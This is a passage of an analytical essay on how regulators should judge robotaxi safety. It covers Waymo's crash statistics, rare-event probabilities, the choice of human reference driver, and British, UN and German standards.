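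Human drivers also change. They age, lose sleep and buy unfamiliar cars, and insurers don't discard their records each time. A new software version also keeps most of what was in the old one. These are good reasons to keep using miles driven on earlier versions as evidence about ordinary crashes, especially when results from newer versions remain consistent with them.

A software version that is mostly the same as the last one can still behave very differently in uncommon situations. The update that introduced Waymo's school-bus flaw caused no collisions in the cases Waymo reported to NHTSA, so anyone watching only the crash rate would have seen no reason to worry.

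Old failures raise the same difficulty as old successes. A company that says it has corrected a flaw is asking regulators to treat its earlier failures as the record of a previous driver. That may be reasonable, but it also needs evidence. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus correction had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The entries on freeways also continued after the summer's corrections.

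Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and it describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation." A regulator who accepted the statistics in place of the safety case would require less of Waymo than the company requires of itself.

### Once in a billion miles

Some conditions are so rare that Waymo's cars may never have met them. Take one that arises on average once in a billion miles, which makes it far rarer than a loose mattress. If encounters follow a Poisson process, the chance of none in 271 million miles is

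e^(−271/1,000) ≈ 0.76

If there are ten such conditions, the cars will on average have met two or three. Even a perfect record would contain no direct evidence of how the cars handle the others.

| A condition that arises once every | Chance of not meeting it in 271 million miles | Occurrences a year in all American driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | almost none | 320,000 |
| 100 million miles | 7% | 32,000 |
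| 1 billion miles | 76% | 3,200 |
| 10 billion miles | 97% | 320 |

The last column is based on the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022. Waymo would need to drive about 3 billion miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a once-in-a-billion-mile condition at least once. That would take almost 15 years at its pace in the spring of 2026.

An individual driver's experience has a far bigger gap. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles and has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of encountering any particular condition of this kind. That is enough to answer anyone who wants a robotaxi's record to include every rare event.

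The licensing argument is weaker when the question is whether robotaxis are safer than people, because nobody uses one person's record to judge how people in general cope with freak events. The human data in Teoh and colleagues' study cover about 222 billion miles. A condition that arises once in a billion miles would have occurred about 222 times over that distance, and the human crash rate already includes the resulting crashes that police recorded. Waymo's vehicles have most likely never encountered such a condition in the miles on their record.

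This difference may not matter much. Human drivers are involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on city streets. A robotaxi that killed someone every time it met the condition would add one fatal crash per billion miles, less than 5 per cent of the human rate. Ten such conditions would add nearly half the human rate, but only if every encounter with them was fatal.

Hundreds of lethal conditions could not easily stay hidden either. If each arose once in a billion miles, a hundred of them would together arise once every 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 27 encounters by now. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death. Allowing for chance, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 32 per billion miles, compared with about 210 for the human benchmark. This upper limit covers all conditions on those roads combined, including ones the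 cars have not met. A good average is therefore evidence about rare events as a group, provided that the roads and the software stay much the same.

The ceiling limits how often serious crashes happen, not how many people die in each. Suppose that once in a billion miles, stalled robotaxis block the road out of a town during a wildfire and 30 people die. That would add 30 deaths per billion miles, nearly three times the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but there would still be a 76 per cent chance that it had never happened. Even when a company has an excellent crash record, a regulator needs other evidence about disasters of this size.

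### What simulation and incident reports can add

Developers can rehearse some situations their cars have not met. Before Waymo offered passengers freeway rides, it generated many artificial scenarios by varying its own car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surroundings, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It also worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for freeway driving, but a year later one of its cars tried to pass the Highway Patrol during a traffic break.

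The rehearsals may have prevented many other failures, which the news would not have reported. But roadworks and police cars are obvious freeway hazards, so rarity can't explain why the cars mishandled them. Simulation is most useful when developers know the kind of situation and need thousands of variations on it. Even then, they need evidence from the road that the simulated roadworks resemble real ones in the ways that affect the car.

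Incident reviews examine what happened on the road, whether or not there was a crash. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of failures, has one entry for the 13 cars that drove into freeway roadworks in April and May. The flood recall that Waymo reported to NHTSA began with one car. For a rare condition, one well-investigated incident can be more informative than a hundred million uneventful miles.

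Reviews can even give a rough idea of how much the cars have yet to meet, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. The number of kinds of unusual condition that a fleet has met exactly once, divided by the miles it has driven, estimates how often it will meet a kind that is new to it. If there were ten such conditions, each arising on average once in a billion miles, then after 271 million miles a fleet would on average have met about two of them exactly once and seven or eight not at all. Two divided by 271 million is between 7 and 8 per billion miles, which matches how often the unmet conditions would arise.

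To use the method, a company would have to log every strange encounter, including those its cars handled well, which never appear in crash reports. It would also have to decide which encounters count as the same kind. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. If the company files both under "roadworks", it will treat them as repeats of one kind of encounter and expect fewer surprises than if it files them separately.

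Incident counts are also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. The summer's corrections helped a great deal if its cars drove ten times as far on freeways in the autumn, but very little if they drove the same distance.

Roadworks are common enough to test directly, unlike a condition that occurs once in a billion miles. Waymo can count how often its cars would have entered a closed lane if the specialist at the wheel had not stopped them. If they passed 3,000 varied closures without a failure, the true failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet that passed 300 closures a day would still enter a closed lane about every three days, roughly as often as Waymo's cars did in the weeks before the ban.

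## Which human driver sets the standard

The reference driver is the kind of human, real or modelled, that an automated driving system must match or beat to meet a standard. The choice of reference driver can determine whether a robotaxi passes. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is measured against everyone who drives on the same streets, including people who are drunk, half asleep or reading a message. A regulator could reasonably ask for a comparison with a better driver.

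### One robotaxi, four drivers

Imagine a robotaxi that never drinks or looks at a phone, but rolls through stop signs whenever its software calculates that the way is clear. It crashes 1.8 times per million miles. On the same streets, drunk or distracted people drive 5 per cent of the miles and crash 40 times per million. Sober, attentive people who speed or follow too closely drive 45 per cent and crash 3 times per million. Careful and competent people drive the other half and crash once per million. With these invented numbers, the average human rate is

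0.05 × 40 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.50 × 1 = 3.85

| Reference driver | Crashes per million miles | The robotaxi's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, including the drunk and distracted | 3.85 | 53% lower |
| Sober and attentive driver | 1.95 | 8% lower |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.00 | 80% higher |
| Careful and competent driver in a new car | 0.75 | 140% higher |

The last row assumes that automatic emergency braking and other modern aids prevent a quarter of a careful driver's crashes. The robotaxi does well against the average driver because drunk and distracted people have more than half of the human crashes in a twentieth of the miles. Any driving software has this advantage, since it doesn't get drunk or distracted.

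Including drunk and distracted drivers in the human average is unlikely to explain Waymo's record. For Waymo's cars to injure people as often as sober, attentive drivers do, drunk and distracted drivers would have to account for more than 82 per cent of human injury crashes. About 30 per cent of American road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver. Distraction adds an unknown amount, since few drivers admit to it, but probably not enough to reach 82 per cent. Comparing Waymo's cars with careful and competent drivers is much harder because police records don't identify those drivers.

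Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, explain why the age of the car also matters. Suppose automated vehicles kill 10 per cent fewer people than human drivers do, and the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver could then make the car more dangerous than if a person drove it. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Waymo's safety advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from having newer cars, since it barely shrank when Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars only with newer human-driven ones.

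The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce deaths should compare them with the drivers they will replace, in the cars those people own. To find out whether the software drives well, the regulator should compare it with a good driver in the same car.

### A driver whose eyes are on the danger

Waymo's researchers have built a model of a sober, attentive driver, which they call NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). It represents someone already looking in the right direction when another road user does something dangerous. Waymo runs its own software and the model through the same simulated conflicts and compares how many collisions each has and how many of those would injure someone.

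The model has no fixed reaction time, because people respond faster to a sudden event than to one that builds up slowly. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, the researchers mark when the surprising event starts and when it ends, and call the interval between them the ramp-up time, r. The response time is then

T = a + br

where a and b come from data on people who had their eyes on the road. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the model driver would respond after 0.8 seconds to a car that brakes hard within half a second, and after 1.7 seconds to one that drifts out of its lane over two seconds. The model driver then brakes harder and harder up to a maximum, and can also swerve, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

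Lowering *a* has much the same effect as picking a faster-reacting person from the population. At 40 miles per hour, reducing it by 0.2 seconds shortens the distance travelled by 3.6 metres. The company can therefore make its own test stricter or easier by changing *a*, so an outside assessor would want to know which value it used and why.

In 2022 John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers tested the model on some of the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They put it in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and the software reduced it by 93 per cent.

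Real drivers had failed to avoid every crash in the set, so almost any substitute would look good, and the 62.5 per cent doesn't measure how much better attentive people are in general. The comparison between the model and the software is fairer because both were tested on the same crashes. But the gap is only one crash in eight, and it comes from a small set run on the company's own simulator.

The test also starts too late to measure care, since a careful driver who sees a flapping mattress drops back before a conflict develops. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car because it had predicted that the other car would have to turn off. The other car went straight on, the robotaxi stopped in its lane, and they collided. A model of how a driver responds to danger can help judge the emergency stop, but most of the fault lay in the decision to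 turn. Britain's Department for Transport has remarked that one operator's ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". That resemblance is much weaker in avoiding danger than in reacting to it.

### Careful and competent in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the statement as a detailed account of what society may expect from self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without the vehicles.

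The phrase comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that it is already a legal benchmark for people. A court uses it to decide whether someone drove badly on a particular occasion, and does not need to know how often careful drivers crash.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) stay close to that origin. Most of the ten describe behaviour: obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, responding to the emergency services, and staying within the vehicle's limits. The department chose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent, rather than "higher than" it, arguing that nobody had defined a higher standard and that exceeding the UN's rules would delay the benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents had supported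 the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent had opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that machines could meet this one.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials are too small to give significant results, police data are unreliable in some regions, and crash counts arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer overall.

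An examiner infers from a driving test how the driver will perform afterwards, and that inference is less secure for machines than for people. The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Britain plans to check whether the inference holds, since the transport secretary must report every year on how the vehicles perform.

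According to the Department for Transport's summary of responses, some people who answered the government's call for evidence complained that the proposed system relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases. They compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers, in which an examiner assesses the learner.

None of the ten draft principles requires complete training data. Under the tenth, which comes closest, any data from human drivers that developers or officials use to judge a vehicle's safety should be representative of comparable places and of British drivers who are sober, undistracted and law-abiding. Such a dataset can still lack many rare events. Many respondents wanted assessors to consider how a system handles rare scenarios, which a company can show by testing without claiming to have covered them all. The department published the draft for consultation in June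 2026.

### From a formula to a safety case

The United Nations first defined its careful driver numerically in the guidance to UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since 2021 and covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. The guidance models how a competent and careful human responds when another car cuts in. Once that car has moved 0.375 metres off its line, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. A collision counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it.

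If the other car is travelling 20 kilometres per hour more slowly, the gap closes by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The collision is therefore preventable if the gap was more than about 10 metres. Someone who took 1.5 seconds to react, Green's estimate for a sudden intrusion, would need 12 metres, so the model driver is quicker than most surprised people. A machine that braked after 0.1 seconds would need only 4 metres, so it could prevent crashes at gaps of 4 to 10 metres that count as unpreventable under the model.

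The newer rules cover automated driving systems in general and depend much less on formulas. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved them on 24 June 2026 in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The other, draft UN Regulation 185, would let a manufacturer get approval in one country and have others recognize it.

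According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July, gives them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore still a draft in early December 2026 and can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

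The draft requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its drafters rely more on a safety case, on-road monitoring and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the "competent and careful" standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the explanation could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. Two companies could then meet the same requirement with quite different ideas of what a competent and careful driver is.

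The UN rules don't seem to require complete training data either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm summary, describes a safety case that must show that no unreasonable risk remains, much as the industry's voluntary standards do. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), from a company that sells vehicle security software, adds that the system must prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Under that wording, a developer could hardly use a gap in its dataset as an excuse. Loads fall off cars often enough for anyone to foresee it, even if the training data has no example of a fallen mattress. The developer would not need an example of an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

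### A positive balance of risks

Matching a human driver is only a minimum, and people disagree about how much better a machine should be. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave an influential answer in 2017. Under its second rule, licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks" (quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough*, 2019). Its third rule allows technically unavoidable risks if that balance is positive.

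The rule excludes one argument for haste, that society should tolerate more deaths now to perfect a technology that will save many more lives later. But it doesn't specify which human driver to use for comparison. An industry paper published by the BMW Group compares automated systems with average human driving, the easiest standard to beat.

A positive balance can also hide an increase in risk for some people. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance but puts pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it, at greater risk. The commission's defenders can reply that it wrote "at least" a reduction in harm and put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. Another of its rules forbids sacrificing people who are not involved in creating the risk. Koopman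 and Widen accept a positive balance as necessary but deny that it is sufficient, which seems the best reading of the commission as well.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that demanding much more than a positive balance would cause deaths. They modelled American road deaths under policies that released automated vehicles when they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than human drivers. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), releasing them when they were only somewhat better saved more lives over thirty years than waiting for near perfection. In many of their scenarios the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

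Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did a tenth of the driving, they would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. A country that spent those ten years waiting for cars that were 90 per cent safer would lose those lives, and it might have to wait longer because developers learn from cars on the road.

The best reply is that nobody could know that the cars were 10 per cent safer. Kalra's own earlier calculation with Paddock implies that proving even a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. Cars that were 10 per cent more dangerous would look much the same at first and cause 400 extra deaths a year. Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. At the same share of driving, a backlash that delayed the 90 per cent safer cars by two years would lead to 7,200 more deaths,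 which is more than the early release had prevented.

Both objections have less force against a company whose measured advantage is already large. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the benefit is too great to withhold. It contrasts this view with a forthcoming book, one of whose authors replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. That reply is weak because trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group. But the monitors also work independently of the drug's maker and apply rules fixed in advance. The case for expanding robotaxis quickly would be stronger if someone monitored them this way.

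### Ten times safer

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of crash victims and bereaved relatives, considers the human benchmark far too low. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), it likens that benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. The group's proposal, *Safety First, Always*, would require automated vehicles to have at most a tenth as many deaths, injuries and crashes per mile as human drivers on average before full commercial release. It would also require them never to be worse than human drivers in any operational design domain.

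The review in Changing Lanes, by a writer who contributed to the framework and endorses it, claims that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard. It cites a 94 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes and an 82 per cent reduction in all injury crashes. A tenfold improvement requires a 90 per cent reduction, so Waymo meets the standard for serious-injury crashes but not for all injury crashes, where it is about 5.6 times safer. To meet it there, Waymo would have to cut its remaining injury crashes by 44 per cent, although almost half of them are rear-end collisions.

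The rule would therefore keep what may be the world's safest robotaxis from full release, leaving those miles to people who injure others more than five times as often. Supporters can answer that the rule allows supervised pilots at lower safety levels, such as twofold and fourfold improvements, so developers could still save lives and gain experience. How much this helps depends on how many cars a pilot may include.

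The rule that automated vehicles must not be worse than human drivers in any domain addresses a real danger, as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes showed, but it is hard to apply to deaths. Human drivers have 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles were no worse, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and the same distance again for each additional domain with a similar rate. Changing Lanes recommends judging each domain by injuries, insurance claims and illegal driving, which happen often enough to measure.

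### What people say they want

Surveys also find that people want self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen report a 2018 study by Peng Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate self-driving vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Judged by injury crashes, Waymo would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one.

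In three studies with more than 4,500 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that many people would ride in a self-driving car only if it were extremely safe, partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will see a car that is 30 per cent safer than the average driver as 40 per cent more dangerous than driving themselves (0.7 divided by 0.5 is 1.4).

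Most people can't be much safer than the typical driver, so a regulator who adopted survey respondents' demands would base the law on a common overestimate of one's own driving. Respondents also give up nothing by asking for more safety, whereas delaying the cars leads to more deaths. Yet the overestimate affects who will use the cars, and some respondents really are careful drivers, for whom a car that only beats the average would be no safer than driving themselves. Pedestrians have a different complaint, since they face the risk whether or not they trust the car.

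When people ask for automated vehicles to be many times safer than human drivers, they may also be asking for a comparison with a better driver. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They described good driving by what drivers do and seldom by crash statistics.

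### The rolled stop sign

Courts also judge what a driver did in a particular incident. Koopman and Widen argue that a good average safety record should never excuse a negligent act, because the law gives nobody who saves a thousand lives "a coupon for one free homicide". A person who runs a red light drunk is still guilty after forty years of perfect driving. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, they want the law to hold the manufacturer responsible as it would a human driver, even if the company's cars have halved the death rate.

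They imagine a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. Few people would accept such a fleet, although it would pass almost any test based on averages. American regulators have acted on a similar view. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, though it knew of no crash that the feature had caused.

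The strongest objection is that taking a fleet off the road for each negligent death would leave its miles to human drivers, who are negligent more often. When a person drives negligently, the victim can claim damages and a court can take away that person's licence, while millions of others keep driving. No such limited penalty exists for software that runs in every car. But Koopman and Widen propose making manufacturers answer for the harm and keep negligent driving to a minimum, not banning a fleet after one bad act. A regulator can enforce both requirements while using the average to help decide whether the fleet should operate at all.

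The objection is also stronger when a car makes a mistake than when it breaks a traffic rule by design. If a robotaxi misses a stop sign behind a branch, its mistake is much like a person's, and its developer can correct it. A robotaxi designed to roll through stop signs follows a decision someone made in advance for every car. The closest human case is a taxi company that tells its drivers to ignore stop signs when the road looks clear, and no licensing authority would accept that policy even if the drivers had a good crash record.
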